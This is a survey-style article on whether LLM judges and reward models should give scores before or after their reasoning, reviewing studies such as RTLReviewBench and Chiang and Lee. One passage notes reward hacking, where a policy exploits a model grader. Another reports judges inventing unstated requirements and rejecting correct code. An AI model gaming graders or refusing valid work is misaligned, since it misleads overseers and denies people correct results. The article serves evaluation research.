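# Score-First and Reasoning-First Ordering in Model Evaluations and Reward Models

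## What a model judge writes, and in what order

Developers and researchers often use one language model, called a *judge*, to grade the output of another. The judge reads a task, one or more responses and usually some criteria, then returns a *verdict*, which is either a score for a single response or a choice between several. Many judges also write a *rationale* that gives reasons for the verdict. The rationale can come after the verdict, as an explanation of it, or before, as reasoning that the verdict can draw on.

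Model judges are an alternative to two older ways of grading, by code and by people. Code can quickly check whether an answer matches a known string, but it can't tell whether a summary left out the main point. People can, but they are slow and expensive. RAND describes the evaluation of open-ended tasks as often stuck between naive automatic metrics and costly human grading. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, advises them to avoid human grading where they can and to use a model for complex judgments after testing that it grades reliably. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) named scalability and explainability as the two benefits of a model judge, though only a judge that writes a rationale offers explainability.

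Verdicts have two main uses. In an evaluation they measure a model, for instance by its average score over a thousand questions. In training, a verdict becomes a *reward*, a number that a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses to adjust the model being trained (the *policy*) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates this use in language models to around 2022 and to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a model to those choices, and the policy then trains against the fitted model. A later variant, included in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), replaces the human annotators with an AI system to save money. Judges also pick the best of several sampled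 responses ("best-of-N" selection) and filter training data.

The same judge can provide scores for evaluations and rewards for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a tool, which the company is now retiring, that did both. A wrong verdict in an evaluation distorts a measurement, but in training, the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. OpenAI warns developers that a policy can score highly with the model grader but poorly with human experts, a failure called *reward hacking*.

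### One token at a time

A language model produces text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one to add to the text. The model's only input at step t is the pair that Pan and colleagues write as (x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>), where x is the prompt and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the tokens generated so far. It can't use later tokens, because they don't exist yet, and it can't change the ones it has already written. This is called *autoregressive* generation.

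So if a judge writes its score as the third token and its reasons as tokens four to 150, the reasons can have had no effect on the score. Let x be everything the judge reads, s the score and r the rationale. A judge that reasons first generates the pair with probability

p(r | x) · p(s | x, r)

and a judge that scores first generates it with probability

p(s | x) · p(r | x, s).

When a judge writes its reasoning first, the score depends on both the input and the rationale. If it writes the score first, the score depends only on the input, and the rationale depends on the score.

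Some made-up numbers illustrate the reasoning-first product. Suppose a response contains an arithmetic error. The judge's rationale identifies the error 70% of the time, and the judge then gives a low score with probability 0.95. In the other 30% of cases, the rationale misses the error and the probability of a low score is only 0.2. The overall probability of a low score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. This probability would be higher if the judge's rationales identified the error more often. If they identified it less often, the judge might do worse than if it had written no rationale.

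The equations alone don't show that order matters, because probability theory allows the same joint distribution to be split either way, and a judge with perfectly consistent probabilities would give the same scores in both orders. Real models aren't guaranteed to be that consistent. A score-first judge has to work out the score in the computation that precedes one token, while a reasoning-first judge can spread the work over a hundred tokens and read its own intermediate results. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page on how its Claude models reason, describes the single-pass case as one with "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". Experiments are needed to show whether a given judge makes good use of the extra tokens.

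### The same grade in four formats

In this example, a judge must score a response for correctness from 1 to 5. The question is "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The response is "From 14:40 to 16:40 is 2 hours. From 16:40 to 17:05 is 35 minutes. The journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes." The right answer is 2 hours 25 minutes.

| Format | What the judge generates, in order |
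|---|---|
| Score-only | 2 |
| Score-first | Score: 2. Reason: the method is sound, but 16:40 to 17:05 is 25 minutes, not 35. |
| Reasoning-first | Reason: the method is sound, but 16:40 to 17:05 is 25 minutes, not 35. Score: 2. |
| Hidden reasoning, then a score-first answer | (Hidden: 14:40 plus 2 hours is 16:40. Then 20 minutes to 17:00 and 5 more makes 25. The response has 35, so it is wrong.) Score: 2. Reason: the last step is off by ten minutes. |

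The example favors the score-first judge, which happened to write a 2. If it had written a 5, its explanation might still have mentioned the missing ten minutes, but the score would have remained a 5.

Both visible orders are in use. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a judge template that asks for an explanation, then a final answer on a five-step scale from "Not at all" to "Yes", with each part in its own tags. OpenAI's grader has a template that puts the numerical score first, in a field called "result", and a list of reasoning steps second, in a field called "steps". OpenAI says this format gives the model some space to think through the reasoning behind the score. That description doesn't fit a model without hidden reasoning, such as GPT-4o (a supported grader), if it fills in the fields in the printed order, because it would write the score before doing that thinking.

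Whether a model fills in the fields in order depends on the software around it. Many judges return JSON, a text format made of named fields, under a *schema* that fixes which fields may appear. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a user forum thread, *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, the output follows the order of the fields in the schema. Google announced the same behaviour for Gemini 2.5 and later models in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, its models instead output required fields first, in schema order, and then optional fields. A developer who lists an optional rationale above a required score therefore gets a score-first judge, probably without realizing it. Marking both fields as required restores the intended order.

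### Hidden reasoning comes before either order

The last row of the table now describes many judges in practice. A *reasoning model* generates a stretch of working before its visible answer, and the developer usually sees a summary of that working or nothing at all. The visible answer can follow any template. If h stands for the hidden text, a reasoning model with a score-first template generates its output with probability

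p(h | x) · p(s | x, h) · p(r | x, h, s).

A reasoning model given a score-first template writes the score before the visible rationale but after its hidden reasoning. The template only determines how the model presents the result. With a score-only template, the model also reasons before it scores. Anthropic's guide to evaluations includes a sample judge whose prompt ends with "Output only the number", and the sample code sends it to Claude Opus 5.5, which, as Anthropic notes elsewhere, rejects any request to turn its thinking off. OpenAI's sample grader runs on a reasoning model, o4-mini, at medium effort, so its "result" field comes before "steps" but after hidden reasoning.

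Reasoning models do not always reason before they write visible text, which makes the visible format an even poorer guide to when they reasoned. Claude models with adaptive thinking can skip the hidden text on requests they classify as simple, which may well include grading a short answer. GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the effort setting "none", according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, but it uses fewer tokens on easier tasks. Some OpenAI models can also write visible text before or between stretches of thinking. OpenAI's interface reports how many reasoning tokens a response used, so researchers can check whether a judge reasoned before it scored. Without that check, a comparison of score-first and reasoning-first prompts on such a model may only compare two layouts.

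In an earlier version of its evaluation guide, Anthropic told developers to have the judge think first, then score, and then discard the reasoning. In the current version, it tells them to use a grader with thinking on. Some Claude models may now refuse a request for step-by-step reasoning in a visible field because they treat it as an attempt to extract their internal reasoning, so Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

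### Why designers choose each order

The argument for reasoning first is that it makes the verdict better informed. A judge that has worked out the train journey itself can compare the response with its own answer. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) holds that explanations make verdicts more accurate and closer to human ones, and Anthropic's guide claims that reasoning first improves performance, especially on tasks that need complex judgment. This is reasonable general advice, but the effect depends on the judge and the task, and reasoning first sometimes makes performance worse.

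The simplest argument for putting the score first is that it can save tokens. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to score hundreds of thousands of text continuations. It adapted prompts that had asked for an explanation and then a score. Moving the score to the front reduced each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, or from 45 million to 3 million for 300,000 judgments, and agreement with human annotators also rose. The saving depends on omitting the explanation, because a judge that scores first and then explains itself in full uses about as many tokens as one that explains itself first. Shorter judgments are also faster, which matters in training because the policy can't learn from a response until its reward arrives.

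A score in a fixed place at the start is also easy for a program to find. A reasoning-first judge may write several numbers before its final score, or hit its token limit before it reaches the score. Hidden reasoning counts towards such limits, and OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. A missing score can harm training. OpenAI's grader turns any non-numeric output into a 0, so if the judge failed to produce a number, a good response would get the same reward as a terrible one.

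Some designers also want the score to be independent of the rationale. When the judge writes the score first, a mistaken claim in the rationale can't affect the score, and the score doesn't vary with which rationale is sampled. The probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores are also available immediately, before a rationale has narrowed them. The rationale that follows can still help a person audit the verdicts, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge reached them than a rationale written before the score.

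### Reward models that output a number and reward models that write

A *scalar reward model* is the extreme case of the score-only format. It writes no text, so the question of order doesn't arise. Its developers start with a language model and replace the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt and a response, the model returns, say, 1.3. Liu and colleagues call these models discriminative.

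The usual training data are pairs of responses, with a label for the one that a person preferred. The *Bradley-Terry model* connects such choices to scores. If response A gets reward r_A and response B gets r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

With r_A = 1.3 and r_B = 0.5, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that the person chooses A is about 0.69. Training adjusts the model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B, so the less expected choice changes the two rewards more. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so 101.3 and 100.5 would also give 0.69. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, this training does not ensure that a reward of 1.3 means the same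 thing for different prompts. If people have given absolute ratings, developers can instead train the model to minimise the squared error between its number and theirs. If responses are labelled only as right or wrong, they can train it as a classifier.

A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as text, usually after a rationale, and a program extracts the reward from that text. An off-the-shelf model with a grading prompt counts as one, and Liu and colleagues regard this kind as the most common. Others are trained specifically to judge. All the choices about order apply to both kinds. Hybrid models write a critique and then produce a number through a separate output layer.

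Judges also differ in how many responses they see at once. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes a judgment as R = J(C<sub>1</sub>, …, C<sub>n</sub>), where J is the judge, the C's are the candidate responses and R is the result. With n = 1 the judging is *pointwise*, and each response gets its own score. With n = 2 it is *pairwise*, and the judge names the better response. Pairwise judging is easier in one respect, since the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. But it takes more judgments when there are many candidates. Scoring eight responses takes eight pointwise judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. One response must also come first in the prompt, and some judges favor a response because of where it appears, which is called *position bias*.

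A pairwise judge can use any of the four formats. In the score-first format it writes "B" and then its reasons. In the reasoning-first format it compares the two responses in prose and ends with "B".

### How researchers measure a judge

A judge's scores are commonly evaluated by their *correlation* with human ratings, which runs from 1 (the judge's scores rise and fall exactly with the human ones) through 0 (no relation) to −1. Some correlation measures use the scores themselves, and others use only their ranks. Neither kind changes if the judge gives every response one point too many.

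A judge's choices are measured by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response that a person or an answer key marks as better. Guessing gets 50%. The same measure works for a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately, if the higher score counts as its choice. On a five-point scale the two scores will often tie, so the judge's accuracy depends on how the experimenter counts ties.

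Most of the benchmarks that matter for the ordering question consist of pairs of responses. Liu and colleagues describe RewardBench as the first comprehensive one. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the items cover chat, reasoning and safety. RewardBench 2 has newer and harder items. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and whether style affects its judgment. JudgeBench uses difficult pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues caution that accuracy on pairs may not predict how well a reward model works at selecting among many responses or training a policy. A change of order that raises a judge's RewardBench score by a few points could therefore make no difference to the model trained with that judge, or even make that model worse.

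## Experiments that change only the order

A clean test of order would keep the judge, the items and the wording the same and move only the rationale. Few experiments do this. Prompts that ask for reasons first often word the request differently or ask for more reasons, and either change could affect the verdict. The early studies also used models that are now several generations old, but they are still worth knowing, partly because one of them produced a result that at first seems impossible.

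### ChatGPT and the explanation it had not yet written

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) rate texts from two collections that already had human ratings. SummEval contains summaries of news articles, and Topical-Chat contains replies in conversations. One of the attributes rated in Topical-Chat is groundedness, which is whether a reply uses a supplied piece of knowledge. For every text and attribute, they sampled 20 outputs, averaged the ratings, and correlated the averages with the human ratings. The table gives Pearson's r, a correlation of the scores themselves.

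| Attribute | Score-only | Open question | Score-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
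| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.394 | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

Reasoning-first did better than score-first on seven of the eight attributes, by 0.046 on average. Score-first did better on the relevance of summaries, 0.509 to 0.444. Chiang and Lee did not consider either order significantly better. They advised developers to ask for an explanation either before or after the score, or to average the ratings from both prompts. They also reported Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. On SummEval, each order has the higher tau on two attributes. On Topical-Chat, the printed tau values for the two orders are identical on all four attributes, which is probably a copying error, so only r is usable there.

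Score-first ratings agreed better with human ratings than score-only ratings did. The gap averages 0.123, much larger than the gap between score-first and reasoning-first. This is odd because a score-first output, up to the number, looks just like a score-only output. Chiang and Lee suggested that when ChatGPT has to explain a rating, it tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to explain.

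These results are consistent with the rule that a score can't depend on later text, because the request for an explanation is part of the prompt x and can change p(s | x) before the judge has explained anything. Any other change of wording could do the same, and the "open question" column suggests that wording accounts for most of the effect. The score-only prompt ended with the name of the attribute and the words "score only". For the open question, Chiang and Lee instead asked how coherent (or fluent, or natural) the sample was on a given scale, and left the form of the answer free. ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number, but the average correlation rose by 0.093, about three quarters of the gain that score-first showed over score-only, with no request for an explanation. That leaves only 0.030 for the "easy to explain" hypothesis to account for, and this difference is very uneven.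 Score-first's correlation was 0.185 higher than the open question's on the relevance of summaries, but 0.047 lower on the coherence of replies.

A developer who finds that a score-first prompt beats a score-only prompt can keep the score-first prompt and stop generation right after the number. This gives the same scores for the price of the score-only prompt.

### Small gains, confounded gains and a null result

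*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) reversed a widely used score-first template. The original, from the evaluation of the chatbot Vicuna, asked for two scores on the first line and a comprehensive explanation below. The new template asked for the explanation, as "evaluation evidence", and then the scores. For each of 80 questions, three of the researchers labeled which of two chatbots had answered better, or whether they had tied. GPT-4 agreed with the majority label 52.7% of the time with the old template and 56.5% with the new one. ChatGPT went from 44.4% to 52.6%. These gains amount to about three questions for GPT-4 and six or seven for ChatGPT. They are in the same direction as Chiang and Lee's averages, but their size could easily have been different with another 80 questions.

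*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect with a weak judge, Falcon-7b-instruct, on Amazon's internal data. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.07 when the model rated first and 0.28 when it analyzed first. When rating first, the model called nearly every dialogue defective and recognized only 1% of the satisfactory ones, compared with 39% when it analyzed first. Some of its rating-first explanations also disagreed with its ratings. However, the two prompts differed in more than order. The analysis-first prompt told the model to consider the user's goal, the user's feedback, the system's response and the system's feedback, while the rating-first prompt asked only for an explanation. This list might have helped in either order, or only because the model could work through it before rating.

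In essay grading, the text is useful in itself, because students need feedback whether or not it improves the score. Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, wrote prompts for both orders, some asking for feedback and others for an explanation of the score. They also used four wordings of every instruction, one written by hand and three paraphrases of it, a precaution missing from most studies in this literature. They found that asking a model to explain the score it had predicted improved the scoring, which resembles Chiang and Lee's puzzle. The scoring task had little effect on how helpful the feedback was.

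The best evidence that order can make no difference comes from *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025). *HPSS* treats the position of the rationale (none, before the score, after it) as one of eight adjustable parts of a grading prompt and searches among the 12,960 possible combinations. It estimates an "advantage" for each setting, which is the change in correlation with human ratings relative to the average setting of the same part, and appears to be given in hundredths of a correlation point. For GPT-4o-mini, the advantage was −0.56 with the rationale first and 0.02 with the score first. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was −0.02 with the rationale first and −0.30 with the score first. All four figures are close to zero, given standard deviations across tasks of about 1.3 to 2.0. By comparison, a scale of 1 to 3 lowered the correlation by about 3.5 hundredths for both judges, and making GPT-4o-mini write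 a reference answer along with its rating lowered it by 13.

Wen and colleagues noted that this result disagreed with Chiang and Lee's. Their judges were newer, but the two experiments also produced scores differently. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 sampled outputs, while Wen and colleagues took a single output at the most deterministic setting. An average can distinguish a 3.4 from a 3.6, which a single whole-number score can't. If different rationales lead to slightly different scores, averaging turns that variation into finer distinctions, while a single output reflects only one rationale. Neither paper tested this explanation.

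### A higher score is not a more accurate one

The order can also change how high the scores are overall, which correlation doesn't measure. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) gave four GPT models 25 sets of AI-generated dialogues. Every set had at least one fault, such as repetition or a contradiction between dialogues. The models rated each set from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems).

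With one of the templates, GPT-4 (version 0613) gave an average score of 3.13 in the score-only format, 3.26 score-first and 5.34 reasoning-first. An older GPT-3.5 model went from 4.66 score-first to 5.78 reasoning-first. A later GPT-4 preview was the exception, with 7.69 score-first and 7.54 reasoning-first. In most cases, the models gave the same dialogues higher, meaning harsher, scores when they first wrote down what was wrong with them.

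Chen and colleagues chose not to compare the scores with human ratings because they regarded the task as subjective. The averages also can't show whether the harsher scores were better, because the test included no faultless dialogues. A judge that noticed more faults would have produced the same averages as one that scored everything more harshly.

Suppose moving the rationale adds two points to every score, and a developer discards any dialogue that scores 5 or more. The number of discarded dialogues could change a lot, even though the correlation would stay the same. Scores from score-first and reasoning-first templates are therefore not interchangeable, even when both templates rank responses equally well.

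The scores may have risen because of the prompt, which included special rules. One rule was to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. A judge can apply this rule by counting the issues it has listed, but it has no list yet if it scores first. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules and retested one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. A companion paper, *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024), overlaps so heavily with this one that it adds no independent evidence on the question.

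### RTLReviewBench: moving one field

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) separated the position of the rationale from the instruction to reason, which the earlier studies had not done. Its judges review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 specifications, each with one correct module and one buggy module. Language models made 97 of the bugs while trying to write working code, and engineers planted the other 17. Every correct module passes a simulation test and every buggy one fails it, so the answer key does not depend on human taste. The judge sees a specification and one module, and returns a verdict ("correct", "buggy" or an abstention), a confidence and a reason.

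Mahmud ran 12 models on all 228 modules. In the default prompt, the verdict field came before the reason. Most of the errors were wrongful rejections. The models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones only 59 times. Some misapplied Verilog's rules about the width of numbers. Others added timing or reset requirements that were not in the specification, or flagged legal code as an error.

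A second prompt put the reason first and told the model to trace signals, operators and timing step by step. Accuracy rose by 16 points for GPT-4.1, 12 for GPT-4.1 mini and 11 for Gemma 4 31B. Because this prompt changed two things at once, Mahmud ran the two missing combinations on those three models. One kept the verdict first and added the tracing instruction, and the other only moved the request for a "short explanation" ahead of the verdict. The last two columns give total counts for the three models, which together judged 342 buggy and 342 correct modules.

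| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B | Mean accuracy | Missed bugs | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 69.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% | 73.5% | 9 | 172 |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 67.1% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 72.2% | 10 | 176 |
| Short reason, then verdict | 77.6% | 81.6% | 85.1% | 81.4% | 30 | 96 |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 86.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 86.7% | 30 | 61 |

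Tracing the circuit helped only when the model did it before the verdict. Moving the short reason raised mean accuracy by 7.9 points, and adding the tracing instruction after the verdict lowered it by 1.3. If the two changes had worked independently, together they would have raised accuracy by 7.9 − 1.3 = 6.6 points. They raised it by 13.2, so the interaction added another 6.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 9.6.

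The experiment also rules out longer output as the cause of the gain. When the short reason was moved to the front, GPT-4.1 mini's median output rose only from 100 tokens to 105, but its accuracy rose by 9.6 points. When it wrote a trace after the verdict, its output grew to 315 tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.1 points. None of the three models used hidden reasoning, and every valid response in the two added conditions had its fields in the requested order.

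This result also bears on Chiang and Lee's hypothesis that having to explain a verdict makes a model choose a better one. If that were so, having to justify the verdict with a step-by-step trace should have helped, but it didn't. The test is imperfect because the default prompt already asked for a short explanation. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't count on getting better scores by asking for a longer explanation afterwards.

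Mahmud chose these three models because they had gained the most from the combined prompt, so 7.9 points is an estimate for models that respond well to the change, not for judges in general. After a correction for multiple tests, the gain from order alone was statistically significant for each of the three models, but only barely for GPT-4.1 (p = 0.048) and Gemma (p = 0.046).

### Fewer false alarms, more missed bugs

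Moving the short reason forward eliminated 76 false rejections but increased missed bugs from 9 to 30, a tradeoff that accuracy alone doesn't show. Missed bugs rose from 3 to 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 2 to 12 for GPT-4.1, but fell from 4 to 3 for Gemma. For the two OpenAI models, at least part of the change was that they became more likely to accept code, whether correct or buggy.

Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that separates such a shift from a real improvement in telling the two kinds apart:

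d′ = z(share of buggy modules flagged) − z(share of correct modules flagged),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A judge that merely relaxes or tightens its standard keeps the same d′, if the usual assumptions hold. Calculated from the combined counts, d′ is 1.93 for the default prompt, 1.86 with the trace after the verdict, 1.94 with the short reason first and 2.28 with the trace first. By this measure, order alone did not make the three models any better at telling good code from bad. It corrected a standard that was far too strict, and that was worth 8 points because half the modules were correct. Reasoning carefully before the verdict did improve discrimination. These values are rough, since the first of them depends on only nine missed bugs, and Gemma on its own shows an improvement from order alone.

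Llama 3.3 70B, which was not in the ablation, shows a similar trade-off. With the combined prompt, its false rejections fell from 41.2% to 28.9% and its missed bugs rose from 26.3% to 36.0%, so its accuracy was almost unchanged.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts are used. A reviewer that rejects more than half of all correct modules is useless, because engineers will stop reading its warnings. But in a last check before manufacturing, 21 additional missed bugs could do more harm than 76 false alarms. Benchmarks made from artificial bugs could understate this harm. On 42 designs that had both a real and an artificial bug, the 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in only 9 of 504.

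The direction of the shift also varies. Writing reasons first made GPT models harsher on faulty dialogues and made code reviewers more lenient. In both cases the judges moved away from an extreme. The dialogue judges had started with low scores for texts that all had faults, and the code reviewers had started by rejecting half of the correct modules. Perhaps an immediate verdict reflects a general tendency from the judge's prompt or training, and reasons specific to the item move the verdict away from that tendency, though nobody has tested this directly.

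### Judges that already reason

The combined prompt made little difference for most of the other nine models. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 97.4% of modules right in both orders, with and without extended thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 96.9% to 98.2%, the best result of any single model in the study. These models had little room to improve, so their results alone can't show that hidden reasoning makes the visible order irrelevant. Better evidence comes from two OpenAI models that reason before they answer but still made errors in the default format. o4-mini went from 90.8% to 93.9%, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell from 91.7% to 90.4%, but neither change was significant. GPT-5.4, which used no hidden reasoning in these tests, gained 4.8 points, which also wasn't significant after correction.

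Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote a passage of reasoning before the JSON object that was supposed to be its whole answer. Only a third of its default responses were purely JSON, but Mahmud's program extracted the object anyway. The model gained 0.4 points in the comparison of field orders, which couldn't show much because the model had often done its reasoning before either field.

The short-answer models were also badly overconfident. In the default format they stated their confidence before giving reasons, and Gemma reported complete confidence on 224 of 228 modules but was wrong about a fifth of the time. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. GPT-4.1 scored 0.272 in the default format and 0.135 with reasoning first. Some of that improvement comes from GPT-4.1 being right more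 often.

### Early commitment

In 15 of the default responses, the model gave one verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Gemma approved a module whose specification called for an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs match. It then concluded in its explanation that the module was an XOR gate, which does the reverse, and called it buggy. GPT-4.1 mini rejected a correct module and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct." The program recorded the verdict field in each case. With the reason first, the models got all 15 of these modules right, and none of the 12 models contradicted itself on any other module.

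*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports the same pattern outside judging. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash a car. With a short prompt that told it to analyze the situation and the task before recommending anything, the model correctly chose to drive in all 20 trials. Inside a long production prompt with instructions such as "Lead with specifics", it chose to drive in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response opened by recommending a walk and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. The test used only one question, and the prompts differed in dozens of lines, so the result illustrates early commitment but doesn't show how much of the failure came from order.

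Open contradictions can't explain most of Mahmud's result. The three models in the ablation made 181 errors with the default prompt and 91 with the trace first. Even if all 15 contradictions came from those three models, they would account for only a sixth of the improvement. In the remaining cases, the models either wrote an explanation that agreed with the wrong verdict or explained too little to expose the error. Such errors are harder to catch because a reader sees a verdict and a reason that fit together.

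Sampling more verdicts did not help either. Mahmud drew five default-format responses per module from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 and took the majority vote. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five votes agreed on at least 93% of the modules, and for GPT-5.4 they agreed on the wrong verdict 28 times, which a majority vote cannot correct. Wang and colleagues had more success with reasoning-first samples. GPT-4's agreement with the human labels rose from 56.5% with one sample to 58.7% with three and 60.9% with six. Each sample had its own rationale, which gave the scores more opportunity to differ. But the two studies' tasks and models differ too much to attribute the different results to order. In Mahmud's study, combining different models worked better than resampling one, although a vote of three only matched the best single model.

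### The case for scoring first

The most common argument for scoring first is practical. *JudgeLM* (2023), a family of models trained specifically to compare answers, generates scores first and detailed reasons only "if needed". Users ranking thousands of answers can skip the reasons, which are slow to generate, and users who want to inspect a particular verdict can request them. A reasoning-first judge has to generate its reasons every time, because its score depends on them. The experiments by Wen and colleagues support scoring first for judges and tasks where order makes no measurable difference, because the shorter output takes less compute to generate.

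Some score-first prompts tell the judge to reason before scoring, even though it must print the score first. The "Score-then-Reason" prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to summarize the evidence, assign a score based on that summary, and then print the score followed by the rationale on a single line. Only a model with hidden reasoning can follow those steps in order, which is also true of OpenAI's grader template.

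An explanation written after the verdict can still be accurate. Mahmud audited the explanations for all 1,309 bugs that the 12 models had correctly flagged in the default format. Two language models from different companies checked each explanation against the real defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person reviewed every explanation labeled false. About 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. GPT-4.1 gave false technical reasons for 9 of its detections and GPT-4.1 mini for 8, while Llama 3.3 70B identified the real defect in only 56% of its own. A model that rejects most code will catch many bugs by accident, and a benchmark that checks only verdicts counts those detections as correct. The audit covered only correct detections, so it doesn't show how convincing the explanations for false rejections were.

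Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026) made a different argument in *AutoSec-RAN*, that reasoning first can distort the score. They built an assistant that answers questions about attacks on mobile networks and used Gemma 4 31B to grade it. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer, gives sub-scores between 0 and 1 for faithfulness, correctness, actionability and coverage, and then writes a short rationale. They kept step-by-step reasoning out of the output so that the rationale would not influence the calibration of the sub-scores.

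Designers of reasoning-first judges want the rationale to influence the score, so the argument depends on how good the rationales are. When there are several sub-scores, even a correct remark in the rationale can distort them. For example, a remark about an invented citation should affect faithfulness, but it might also lower the score for actionability. Putting the scores first removes only some of this dependence between sub-scores, because the judge writes the four numbers one after another and can still read the faithfulness score when it chooses the correctness score.

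Gemma 4 31B is also one of the three models in Mahmud's ablation, where a short reason before the verdict raised its accuracy from 78.9% to 85.1% without increasing its missed bugs. This is evidence against the concern, but from a different task. The *AutoSec-RAN* judge has a reference answer and a list of concepts that a good answer should mention, so it has less to work out before it scores. The order could still affect the result, because the assistant's average score was 0.713 and Mishra and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.70. A change of format that lowered the scores by 0.02 would have turned a pass into a fail, even if the judge's ranking of the answers stayed the same.

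## Judging with and without written reasoning

Few studies move a rationale from one side of the verdict to the other. Many more compare a judge that reasons before its verdict with one that answers at once. This comparison helps a developer decide whether reasoning is worth adding, but it can't isolate the effect of order, because a judge that writes 500 tokens before its verdict also does far more computation than one that writes a single letter. A gain could come from the rationale's content or just from the extra computation. Mahmud's experiment avoided this problem because moving a short reason hardly changed the length of the output.

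Training also confounds comparisons that use reasoning models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models usually learn to reason by solving problems with checkable answers, not by judging. A *hybrid* model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, can run with its thinking on or off, so comparing the two modes holds the model's size and knowledge constant. But its written thinking comes from training that an ordinary model never had, so the comparison doesn't show how asking an ordinary model to explain itself first would affect its judgments.

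### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, using the same prompt with thinking off and on. The judge chose between two responses and saw every pair in both orders. RewardBench's Chat Hard category contains pairs that differ in subtle ways, and its Reasoning category contains mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with thinking off and then with it on.

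| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |
| Compute with thinking, 4B | 1.5× | 1.9× | 1.5× | 2.5× |

All three models gained about 10 points on average, but the gains came from different categories. The smallest model gained 19 points on ordinary chat, where the largest had almost no room to improve. On Chat Hard, the smallest model gained only 2 points and still did worse than guessing.

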